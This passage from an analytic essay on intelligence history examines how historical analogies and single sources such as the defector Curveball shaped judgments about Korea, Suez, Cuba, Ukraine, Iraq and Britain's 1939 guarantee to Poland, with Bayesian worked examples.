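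The decision to defend South Korea achieved its aim, since the country survived. Truman then let his army advance into the North to reunify Korea, which brought China into the war. That choice had little to do with whether Stalin had approved Kim's attack. Officials also applied the idea of a centrally directed communist offensive elsewhere. Record notes that the administration had paid little attention to the Vietnamese war against France until the invasion of South Korea, and then suddenly saw it as another front in the same campaign.

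### Eden and Nasser

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan. Anthony Eden had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 in a dispute over concessions to Mussolini, so Jervis's account of which events people recall fits him well. Eden compared the seizure with the Rhineland. He also told President Eisenhower that August that he had never thought Nasser a Hitler, because Nasser had no warlike people behind him, but that the parallel with Mussolini was close. Eden expected Nasser to use the canal to choke Britain's oil supply and then to overthrow friendly governments across the Arab world.

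Nasser had ambitions beyond the canal. He encouraged opponents of pro-Western Arab governments, merged Egypt with Syria in 1958 and sent an army to Yemen in 1962. But Syrian officers had asked for the merger, and when Syria left in 1961 Nasser did not go to war to keep it. Egypt ran the canal competently and agreed in 1958 to compensate the company's shareholders, though it continued to bar Israeli ships. Eden was roughly right about the direction of Nasser's ambitions but greatly exaggerated their scale and danger.

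Record argues that the Munich analogy assumes a state that pursues aggression relentlessly and has the military strength of a great power. He does not discuss Suez, but Egypt had nothing like that strength. He applies this standard loosely, accepting the comparison with the 1930s for Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 1990 while conceding that Iraq was "hardly a great power". He accepts it because Iraq had no military equal in its own region and could have coerced Saudi Arabia. Egypt did not meet even this looser standard, because the Israeli army overran Sinai in about a week in 1956.

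Attacking Egypt would have been poor policy even if Eden had been right about Nasser. Britain and France acted in secret agreement with Israel and without American support. American pressure on the pound helped force them to stop, and Nasser came out of the crisis more popular. Eisenhower also distrusted Nasser, but he thought an attack would unite the Arabs behind Nasser.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

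In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships began carrying large amounts of military equipment to Cuba, and US intelligence had to judge whether nuclear missiles able to reach American cities would follow. *SNIE 85-3-62* (1962), its formal answer, issued on 19 September, judged that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The estimate acknowledged that medium-range missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but said that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean Moscow was far more willing to take risks than it had ever been.

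Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible for the estimate, later explained the analysts' reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). By his account, they had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at how Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier Cold War crises and found them cautious. They also assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet foreign policy "shouted out its negative" to the question of whether the Soviets would run such a risk "in Cuba of all places".

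On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had disagreed with his own analysts for two months. He reasoned from the equipment Cuba was getting, an expensive network of anti-aircraft missiles. On 23 August he asked what so many were for, unless they were meant to stop American aircraft from seeing medium-range missiles. When he received the estimate's conclusions, he cabled back that an offensive base would give Moscow a strong bargaining position in other disputes, so the Soviets "might take an unexpected risk" to get one.

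These warnings appear in *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, a list he compiled three days after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. McCone had a strong motive to make his judgment look good, though the list quotes cables he had sent at the time. It also shows that his guesses varied. On 10 August he suggested that the cargo might be electronic equipment for use against the space launch site at Cape Canaveral, and on 7 September his hunch was about short-range portable missiles. According to one scholarly study, his dissent offers "no interesting general lesson" for intelligence work. That seems too dismissive, because his argument gave the government something specific to look for and a place to look, although a single success can't show that reasoning from equipment works better than reasoning from precedent.

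The analysts correctly identified Khrushchev's main aim but misjudged what he would do to achieve it. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, draws on later historical work to conclude that Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba and thought working missiles would prevent one. The missiles' wider military value seems to have mattered less to him. Fear of an American attack was a large part of why he went ahead, although the analysts had expected it to hold him back. A CIA reconstruction (1964), written without access to Soviet archives, adds that until at least September he believed the United States would very probably accept the missiles.

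Kent's defence was that Khrushchev had blundered. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote, adding that the analysts had understood the American mood better than Khrushchev had. That is true, but their job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, and leaders make mistakes. Smith's main criticism is that nobody tested the assumption that Moscow understood American feeling about Castro. The Soviet precedent was also less uniform than the analysts believed, because Moscow had briefly stationed medium-range nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959.

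The mistaken estimate probably did less harm than the shortage of photographs. According to McCone's list, Rusk, by now secretary of state, worried about losing a U-2, so officials kept the September flights mostly to the edges of the island. On 4 October McCone complained that no aircraft had covered western Cuba for more than a month. Once the photographs arrived, officials used the memory of the 1930s to support different responses. President Kennedy cited it on television on 22 October to explain why he had to act, and he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. According to Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, whom Record quotes, Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, wanted an attack and condemned the blockade as "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

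### Ukraine and the memory of Iraq

In mid-October 2021 President Biden's advisers told him that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine on several fronts. Their evidence came from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. Biden shared some of this intelligence with allies at a summit in Rome at the end of the month. According to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a study published by the US Army War College, the British prime minister took it seriously, but the French, German and Italian leaders found an invasion implausible.

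Two weeks later the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO's ambassadors. French and German officials questioned why Russia would invade and said it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had there. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or an attempt to frighten Kyiv. Some heads of NATO's intelligence services "dismissed the idea of an invasion out of hand" when Haines met them, according to a February 2026 Guardian reconstruction that Jones uses.

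One reason for the doubt was the intelligence failure in Iraq, which Jones says had weakened US credibility. That failure was a fair reason to ask the people giving the warning for more proof, but it was not evidence about Vladimir Putin. Allies who set the American assessment aside still had to explain the troop build-up, which everyone could see. The Intercept (2022) reported that the build-up was far easier to monitor than Putin's intentions.

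Many people interpreted the Russian troop build-up near Ukraine by looking at what Russia had done before. It had massed forces there that April without invading. In November Ukraine's defence ministry described the new build-up as a repeat of the same tactic, used to keep up tension and political pressure. Kent's analysts had reasoned in much the same way about Cuba.

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, so the doubters were wrong about what Putin intended. It is much less clear that the memory of Iraq misled them, because they had reasons to resist the warnings that could have arisen without the Iraq war. The objections Jones records in Brussels mostly concerned Russia's motives and the size of its army. The Americans also held back a lot of raw intelligence to protect their sources. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, thought the warnings lacked detail and feared causing an economic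 panic, although his head of military intelligence publicly predicted an attack in January or February.

The French and German officials who doubted that Putin would invade judged Russia's capability better than American officials did. The Americans were right about Putin's intention but expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Russia failed to take the capital and could not occupy the country. The French and German officials were wrong to infer that Putin would not invade from the fact that he was likely to fail.

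A different memory, of Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, helped the Americans. Several of Biden's officials had been serving under President Obama when Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms took the peninsula before Western governments had settled on a response. In 2021 they began planning early and prepared to expose Russian pretexts for war before Moscow could use them. They already had strong intelligence, so the memory of Crimea explains their preparations better than their belief in the warning.

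The unconvinced allies eventually agreed to plan for an invasion in case the Americans were right, which was sound policy even though they had misread Putin. The United States read him correctly and still failed to deter him, although it helped hold NATO together. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, written in London as the invasion began, pointed out that accurate intelligence does not replace a strategy.

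### The five verdicts

| Case | Precedent | What it implied | Was the reading right? | Was the policy good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Hitler, 1930s | The outbreak of war in 1914 | Germany wants its grievances settled, and the danger is an accidental war | No | Disputed; most historians think not |
| Korea, 1950 | The dictators of the 1930s | Moscow is behind the attack and will attack elsewhere | Right about Moscow's backing, doubtful about the rest | Yes in defending the South; no in the advance to reunify Korea |
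| Suez, 1956 | Hitler and Mussolini | Nasser's first step towards dominating the region | Largely no | No |
| Cuba, 1962 | Earlier Soviet caution | Moscow will not risk placing missiles | Right about the main aim, wrong about the act | Slow to find the missiles, successful afterwards |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | The Iraq failure; earlier Russian build-ups | The warning is unreliable and Putin is bluffing | No | Sensible in planning anyway |

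### Why these cases give no success rate

The cases in the table can't show how often analogies mislead, because people remember them for having gone badly wrong or nearly so. When an analyst says that a rival will behave as it did last year, and it does, there is no inquiry and no one writes a book about it. Kent said that his office produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, or 600 to 960 over the twelve years he had run it by 1964. Most readers today will have heard of only one. He also claimed that "hundreds" of formal estimates had correctly predicted what another government would do. He gave no list and was defending his own office, so his claim doesn't establish a success rate, but it suggests that there could have been many ordinary successes for each famous failure.

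The same problem affects judgments of people like McCone. To know how far to trust a director's hunch when it contradicts the analysts, we would need a record of all the hunches that proved wrong, and nobody keeps one.

A second difficulty is that whoever scores a case already knows how it ended. Truman believed both that Stalin had approved the attack on South Korea and that Stalin was another Hitler. His reading counts as a success on the first claim and a probable failure on the second. The Cuba estimate likewise passes or fails depending on whether it is judged on Khrushchev's aim or on his missiles. Nobody wrote down in advance which claim would count, so a scorer can choose the one that supports a favourite theory of analogies, perhaps without noticing.

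Policies also destroy some of the evidence, so a hard line based on a mistaken analogy can look like a success for decades. Record credits the lessons of Munich with the American decision to contain the Soviet Union after 1945, which he believes kept Moscow from dominating Europe. He may be right, but if Soviet leaders had never planned to march west, the outcome would have looked the same, and supporters of containment would have drawn the same conclusion.

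As with Vietnam, it is also often uncertain whether the analogy an official named produced their reading of the rival. A fair count of how often analogies predicted correctly would need cases chosen before anyone knew the outcome, with the official's expectation written down and dated. None of the historical work discussed here meets these conditions.

### Analogies as warnings

Historians who have studied many cases are still critical. Ernest May concluded in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American officials ordinarily use history badly. Like Jervis, he complained that they seldom look beyond the first parallel they think of, but he thought they could learn to do better.

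Record's verdict is more mixed. He thinks the lessons of Munich were useful against Stalin, reasonable for Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, and blinding in Vietnam. He believes policymakers can learn from history "at the level of generality" but can't use it to predict what will follow from a particular choice. He adds that most policymakers decide mainly on other grounds, such as domestic politics, which is a reason to be careful about blaming an analogy for a bad decision. Like anyone scoring in hindsight, he already knew how each crisis ended when he judged whether the comparison had fitted, which weakens his verdicts.

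The best argument for analogies requires only that a past case suggest a possibility that somebody can then check. *History and Foreign Policy*, a 2016 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, proposes using analogies this way, with officials treating a comparison as the start of an inquiry and setting several past cases side by side.

McCone had seen how the United States installed its own missiles in Britain and Italy. On 16 September 1962, he cabled that the Soviets might package a missile and its equipment so that a unit could be ready a few hours after a concrete pad was poured. The comparison showed that Khrushchev could place missiles in Cuba quickly and in secret, but not that he wanted to. That ability was a good reason to send aircraft over the west of the island.

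Kent warned that if analysts report every bad thing a rival could do, their readers will stop listening, or take fright and choose a disastrous policy. This is a real problem, and how much it matters depends on what a government does with the warning. If McCone had been wrong, the United States would have wasted some flights and perhaps lost a plane. Eden, however, treated his Mussolini analogy as settled and went to war.

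## How does one source come to carry a whole assessment?

A *single-source reading* is an assessment that would change substantially if one informant or document dropped out. Counting the cited sources is a poor way to recognise one. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies reported, citing several sources, that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. Nearly all of the information came from one defector, Curveball, who had made it up.

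No such factories turned up after the invasion of March 2003, and President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to examine the failure. The WMD Commission (2005) told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. Its *Case Study* of Iraq traces how one man's story became an official judgment, through steps that could occur in any agency that studies a closed government.

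### From one report to a firm judgment

Dependence on one source usually starts when there are few others. After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the CIA had no agents of its own there reporting on weapons programmes. When sources are that scarce, an informant who claims to have worked inside such a programme gets far more attention than he would if several colleagues were available to contradict him.

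Analysts also believe a report more readily when it fits what they expect. This is reasonable up to a point, since a claim that agrees with known facts is more likely to be true. But a liar can often learn what his listeners expect from the news or from the questions they ask him, so a good fit does little to help them tell honest informants from dishonest ones.

Secrecy makes an informant's report hard to check. The service that handles him conceals his name and may not let anyone else meet him. Officers who know about his drinking or debts may not know how much the analysts depend on him, and the analysts may never hear about these problems.

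Officials drop caveats as they summarise. An interviewer may record that the informant heard a claim from a colleague and that nobody could confirm it, but a president's briefer has a page at most and keeps only the claim. Analysts then build later assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainty forward, which the WMD Commission calls *layering*.

Finally, a report can seem to be confirmed when it has only been repeated. In *circular reporting*, one report arrives through several channels and is counted as several reports. If German officers pass an informant's story to London and Washington without naming him, and London then shares its conclusions with Washington, an American analyst may think that two services have discovered the same thing. This can also happen inside a single agency. The WMD Commission found that analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of CIA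 reports came from several sources or only one. It also found that a steady run of items in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they all had the same origin.

### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change an estimate. In its odds form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change an official's confidence in the claim.

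Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a secret weapons programme, or odds of 3 to 7. An informant then reports that the programme exists. A genuine informant would report this with probability 0.8 if the programme existed and 0.1 if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 8. If he is genuine, his report therefore raises the odds to 24 to 7, a probability of about 77 per cent.

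Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the source is a fabricator, who would tell this story half the time whether or not the programme exists. If it exists, the probability of hearing the story is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.26. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.6, and the estimate falls from 77 per cent to 53. Most of the drop occurs because the possibility of a fabricator raises the probability of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.26.

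Circular reporting has the opposite effect. If the genuine informant's report arrives through two agencies and the analyst treats the copies as independent, she multiplies by 8 twice and reaches about 96 per cent. She should have multiplied by 8 only once, because the second copy would have arrived whether the report was right or wrong. If she makes the same mistake with the doubtful informant, she multiplies by 2.6 twice and reaches about 75 per cent, almost where she would have been if nobody had questioned him.

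The same rule can be used to judge the informant. The analyst who began 30 per cent sure of the programme should raise her estimate that he is a fabricator from 40 to 52 per cent, because he has told her something she thought unlikely. A colleague who was already 90 per cent sure should lower hers from 40 to 31. Both changes are reasonable, but the colleague would be wrong to cite the informant's reliability as new evidence for the programme, since she trusts him partly because she already believed in it.

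Real analysts don't have these probabilities, because nobody can say precisely how likely a stranger is to be lying. The example still shows that it matters how often a liar would tell the same story and whether a second report had a separate origin.

### How Curveball's reports reached Washington

Curveball, an engineer from Baghdad, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, which draws on interviews with about 30 current and former officials and other experts, he first told immigration officers that he had embezzled government money. He later said he had led a team that fitted out trucks to produce germ weapons. Officers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. They refused to let Americans question him, saying that he spoke no English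 and hated Americans.

The BND usually interviewed him in Arabic through a translator and sent German summaries to a team from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich. The team translated these into English and wrote its own summaries, and the DIA sent almost a hundred reports to other agencies. CIA artists drew the trucks from his rough sketches. The British, who received his information from the BND separately, came to think the trucks could make anthrax spores fit for weapons, although he had described only a liquid slurry that would not work in a bomb or warhead.

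Nobody in Washington found out who the source was. The DIA's human intelligence service told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit" and that judging him was up to the analysts. The analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but they had no way to check whether he had held the job he described.

BND officers later told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had claimed only to have helped assemble one truck-mounted unit, at a site called Djerf al-Nadaf. By their account, he said he had never seen it produce germs, didn't know which germs it was for, and had heard rumours of a fatal accident at the site. In the American version, he was present when the accident killed twelve people. The officers spoke anonymously after the war and had their own reputations to protect, so it is uncertain whether translators and summarisers turned a rumour into eyewitness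 testimony or Curveball told the story in more than one way.

Curveball's information was about capability: he described vehicles and equipment, but not what Saddam Hussein planned to do with them. Even if everything he said had been true, American officials would still have had to work out whether Saddam meant to attack anyone, deter an invasion or keep the factories in reserve.

### The estimate of October 2002

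The agencies' language grew firmer over three years. In 1999, before they had heard of Curveball, they wrote that Iraq was "probably continuing work" on biological weapons. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm that Iraq had made any biological agents. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts were writing that Iraq continued to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. The BND had finished questioning Curveball a year earlier, and the Los Angeles Times found that his information had not changed since. Analysts had instead calculated how much seven mobile factories could produce if they ran nonstop for six months, although Curveball claimed to have seen only one.

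The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgment, appeared days before Congress voted on authorising war. It stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and said that most parts of the programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War of 1991. It described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a president or senator would have taken it to mean that he could be trusted. The summary at the front, which busy readers were most likely to see, also dropped phrases such as "we assess".

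The biological assessment listed three human sources besides Curveball, and each had mentioned mobile facilities in one report. One of them took back his story in October 2003. Another had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again two months later. An aide to the CIA's deputy director told the WMD Commission that without Curveball the assessment would have rested on one human source "but not much more". By that test, the assessment depended on a single source, Curveball.

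The estimate's other judgments depended on Curveball less directly. The claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme relied mainly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes. The evidence on chemical weapons was chiefly satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots, but one analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had no significant chemical programme until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding germ weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the estimate's main judgments were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

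### Who doubted him, and when

Doubts about Curveball arose early. In May 2000 the Germans let one American, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, meet him for a blood test to check whether the supposed accident had exposed him to germs. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. Early in 2001 the BND complained that he was "out of control" and that it couldn't find him. Also in 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf showed a wall across the route his trucks were supposed to take.

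In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as British, told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators. It also said it was inclined to believe much of what he reported, so an analyst who wanted to keep using him as a source could cite the same message in his favour.

The most serious warning came that autumn. Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington and asked for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be inventing his story, and that the BND would deny this in public. Drumheller passed the remarks on but thought they were "no big deal", because he assumed the analysts had plenty of other evidence.

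On 19 December the two sides argued over the source at CIA headquarters. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) identifies Drumheller's subordinate for the region as Margaret Henoch. She said that nobody had properly vetted the man, and that his information had improved while he needed help with asylum and dried up after he got it. The chief analyst on Iraq's germ weapons replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. A participant told the Los Angeles Times that the analyst said at one meeting that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and that Henoch's side answered, "That's where he got it too."

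The deputy director's aide, who had called the December meeting, deferred to the analyst. In a memorandum the next day, the aide listed the reasons for believing Curveball. His reports were technical and detailed, and other intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about mobile fermentation, and American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. A second émigré had reported a mobile facility. Most of these points were only slightly more likely if Curveball's story was true than if it was false. A trained engineer who had lived in Baghdad could describe real buildings and a workable fermenter even if no one had ever built one. The inspectors' documents are better evidence that Iraq had considered the idea, but they would not show that Curveball had worked on it.

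The aide also noted that several allied services had met in 2001 and judged the core of the reporting reliable. They were all evaluating the same man's statements. The WMD Commission concluded that this sort of sharing was one reason Western intelligence services had seemed unanimous about Iraq.

### Powell at the United Nations

Secretary of State Colin Powell spent several days at the CIA removing doubtful material from the speech he was to give to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, but two messages about Curveball did not reach him. On 27 January, the CIA's station in Germany reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information. On 4 February, the man who had met Curveball in 2000 emailed his superiors to question whether the information was valid.

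He told the council that an eyewitness had described Iraq's mobile factories and that other sources had corroborated the account. He also described the deaths of twelve technicians. One of the corroborating sources was the exile whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in a notice nine months earlier. A DIA official who knew about the notice had attended two of the preparatory meetings without realising that the material came from the same man.

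The people who doubted Curveball often assumed that somebody else held the real evidence. A BND supervisor who watched the speech on television told the Los Angeles Times he had thought the Americans "must have tons of stuff" from satellites and special forces. American officials had repeatedly assured his service that there were three or four sources. Drumheller had assumed the same of his own agency's analysts.

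UN inspectors searched Djerf al-Nadaf three days after the speech. They found a solid wall where Curveball's trucks were supposed to drive in and out, and no trace of germs. On 7 March Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the council that searches had produced no evidence of mobile biological factories. The invasion began two weeks later.

CIA investigators in Iraq then learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began, and that he had been abroad when the accident happened. The Germans let a CIA officer question him in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. The CIA and the DIA withdrew all his reports that May.

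### Iraq's record as a precedent

Curveball told analysts what they already suspected. UN inspectors had speculated since 1992 that Iraq might be making germ weapons in vehicles. In 1994, acting on Israeli tips, they stopped "Tip Top Ice Cream" trucks in Baghdad, but the trucks were carrying ice cream. The precedent for the suspicion was Iraq's own conduct before and just after the Gulf War. In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they discovered a much larger nuclear programme than any intelligence service had imagined. They had also estimated that Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to producing more than 30,000.

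This analogy was closer than most because both cases involved the same ruler and the same weapons. The lesson that Saddam hid things well was correct, but analysts used it to explain away evidence that he had nothing left to hide. When satellite images showed the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf, they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They called Iraq's statement that the aluminium tubes were for rockets a "cover story", although in 1996 Iraq had declared rockets made from tubes of the same size and material. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden".

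An empty search can't support the claim that something is there, though it may be only weak evidence against it. Suppose Iraq was so good at concealment that a search would miss a real programme nine times in ten. A search would always find nothing if no programme existed, so the likelihood ratio for an empty search is 0.9. An analyst who began 90 per cent sure that there was a programme should be 89 per cent sure after one empty search and about 76 per cent sure after ten independent ones. Her confidence should fall less if the same trick defeated every search.

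Analysts also demanded much better evidence against the programmes than for them. The CIA's nuclear specialists told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Yet analysts accepted the claim about germ factories on the word of a man whom almost no American had met. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation.

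The agencies could not tell from the precedent what had changed since 1991. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had destroyed his biological and chemical stocks in the early 1990s because he wanted sanctions lifted, but kept obstructing inspectors because he also wanted to look strong. It found that he still intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. The agencies were therefore partly right about his intentions but wrong about his capabilities. The WMD Commission thought they had accepted Curveball's claims about capability mainly because of their assumptions about Saddam's intentions. Yarhi-Milo found similar circular reasoning in American estimates of Soviet forces.

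### The officials' defence

John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, said that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known it might be false. In an April 2005 statement quoted by Prados, he insisted that "no one stepped forward" to object and that he could not understand why officers with doubts had passed up so many chances to raise them. Drumheller says that he warned McLaughlin in person in late January 2003, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, and his calendar did not list one. Two colleagues recalled Drumheller telling them about the conversation, one of them shortly afterward.

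McLaughlin did remember asking the chief analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances. This suggests he knew of some question about the source, though perhaps not how serious it was. Prados finds his and Tenet's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The WMD Commission, which took no testimony under oath, did not decide who was telling the truth. It was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but noted that the criticism had become milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. The caveats in Curveball's reports had also lost detail on the way up.

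Tenet argued that the warnings were weaker than Drumheller claimed. He wrote in his memoirs that the BND's representative later denied having called Curveball a fabricator, and said he had warned only that this was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning contradicted the impression the October estimate gave. Tenet also said that he never saw a letter about Curveball that the head of the BND addressed to him in December 2002, and knew only that the Germans had agreed to public use of the material.

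Defenders of the analysts argued that nobody could reasonably have concluded that Saddam had disarmed, given his record, and that other countries' intelligence services had made the same mistake. The WMD Commission agreed in part. It blamed the analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, but not for suspecting that Iraq had kept its weapons or for failing to learn what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew. The other services' agreement is a weaker defence than it seems, because some of them had also read Curveball's reports.

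Whether political pressure contributed is less settled. The WMD Commission found no case in which an analyst changed a judgment under pressure, but its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes that three Democratic senators had earlier accused officials of pressuring analysts by repeatedly asking them to revise their conclusions. According to Senate investigators, the CIA supervisor who received the 4 February email replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

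## How well have single sources and single documents served?

Israel's clearest warning of war in October 1973 came from one man in London, a few hours before the attack. A cautious official might conclude from the Curveball case that one informant's report should never be acted on until a second confirms it, but that rule would have meant ignoring the London warning. Fifty years later, Israel had a genuine Hamas attack plan in its files and did too little about it. When comparing such cases, it helps to look separately at what the source claimed, what else officials knew at the time, and what they then did.

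### Two alarms before the guarantee of Poland

On 16 March 1939, the day after Germany occupied Prague, Romania's minister in London, Virgil Tilea, told the Foreign Office that his government expected Germany to subdue Hungary within months and then break up Romania. On 17 March he told Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, that in the last few days Germany had demanded control of Romania's exports, on terms that looked to his government very much like an ultimatum. He suggested that Britain and France back a bloc of five eastern states.

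That night British diplomats asked Poland, Greece, Turkey, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union what they would do if Germany attacked Romania. A day later, according to the CIA's *Excerpts from the British Foreign Office Documents*, the Romanian foreign minister told Britain's envoy in Bucharest that there was "not a word of truth" in reports of an ultimatum. He said trade talks with Germany were going on normally and the Germans had been more conciliatory since they took Prague.

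Sir Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, then cross-questioned Tilea, who said that his minister had instructed him to deny the story but that he still believed it, having heard it from a private source in Romania. He now said that the ultimatum had come before the Czech crisis and that his government had already rejected it. On 20 March King Carol told the British envoy that there had never been an ultimatum and called the affair Tilea's "false alarm".

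The denials do not settle the matter, because a government in the middle of talks with Germany had reason to deny an ultimatum whether or not it had received one. The envoy suspected that the king had told Tilea in general terms to impress south-eastern Europe's needs on London, and that Tilea had overdone it. Almost forty years later, Quinlan wrote in *The Tilea affair* that historians still did not know whether there had been an ultimatum, or whether Tilea had invented the story or told it under orders. Tilea may well have been sincere, though a rumour repeated sincerely can mislead as badly as a lie. A diarist who spoke to him, quoted in the Romanian Cultural Institute's *Political Diary 1939-1941*, found him terrified that Romania was about to lose Transylvania.

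Newspapers made the story look better supported than it was. *Economic Ultimatum* (1939), a report in New Zealand's *Dominion*, included both a denial and a claim that well-informed circles in London had confirmed the German demands. Those circles may simply have heard this from Tilea. A contrary judgment was available in Warsaw, where, as *The Problem of Polish-Romanian Cooperation Against Germany in 1939* notes, the Polish government did not believe that Germany would attack Romania.

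*The British Guarantee to Poland, March 31, 1939* (Offstein, 1966), a master's thesis based on published documents and memoirs, concludes that British officials were fairly certain by 19 March that the ultimatum story was false. By then the story had started a search for allies that they could not easily abandon while the press and Parliament were demanding action against Hitler. Papers Past's *Whitehall Watch*, a newspaper dispatch of 21 March, reported that London no longer expected an early attack on Romania but that the Cabinet still thought it urgent to act. Tilea was almost certainly wrong about the ultimatum, but he was right that Germany wanted a hold on Romania's economy, which it gained through a trade treaty Romania signed on 23 March.

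The second alarm was about Poland. Ian Colvin, a *News Chronicle* correspondent recently back from Germany, met Chamberlain, Halifax and a few others in the prime minister's room at the House of Commons on the evening of 29 March. He described troop movements, economic preparations and a press campaign, and said that the Germans "may attack the Poles tomorrow, the next day, the day after, in a week." That night Chamberlain agreed to declare support for Poland at once, and officials drafted the text until one in the morning. Chamberlain announced it to Parliament on 31 March.

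Besides Colvin's report, several unofficial reports of an attack on Poland reached London on 28 and 29 March. Offstein cites the historian T. D. Williams, who suspected that opponents of appeasement inside the government had exaggerated the danger to force Chamberlain to act. If so, some of those reports did not independently confirm Colvin's. Polish officials, meanwhile, were telling British diplomats that Germany was making no threats. The British rightly distrusted them. On 26 March Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, had told the Polish ambassador that Germany must have the port city of Danzig and a route across Polish territory.

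The Foreign Office's own historians write in *What's the context?* (2019) that officials treated the late-March reports with caution because they had been embarrassed in January after passing a false warning to Washington. They also attribute the guarantee to the public's loss of faith in concessions and to advice from the Chiefs of Staff that if Britain had to fight Germany, it should do so alongside France and Poland. Chamberlain told Parliament that he had "no official confirmation" of a planned attack and was not accepting the rumours as true, according to ibiblio's *The Western Guarantee of Polish Independence, March 31, 1939* (1939). Without Colvin, Britain would probably still have moved towards a commitment to Poland, since it was already planning a defence treaty, but he affected the speed and form of that commitment. William Strang, who headed the Foreign Office department concerned,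 called the guarantee "an improvisation".

Germany did invade Poland, but five months later. On 25 March Hitler had told the head of his army that he did not yet want to settle the Danzig question by force. The Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the French history site PHDN, quotes an order of 3 April to prepare an attack on Poland that could begin any time from 1 September. On 11 April, Hitler (1939), in *Directive for the Uniform Preparation of War by the Armed Forces, 1939/40*, still listed that attack as one of several eventualities. According to an account of the meeting on PHDN, he told his commanders only on 23 May that he had decided to attack. Colvin correctly predicted Hitler's next target but got the timing wrong. Even that verdict needs care, because the April orders and the May decision came after the guarantee, which may have hardened Hitler's plans.

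### Marwan and the war of October 1973

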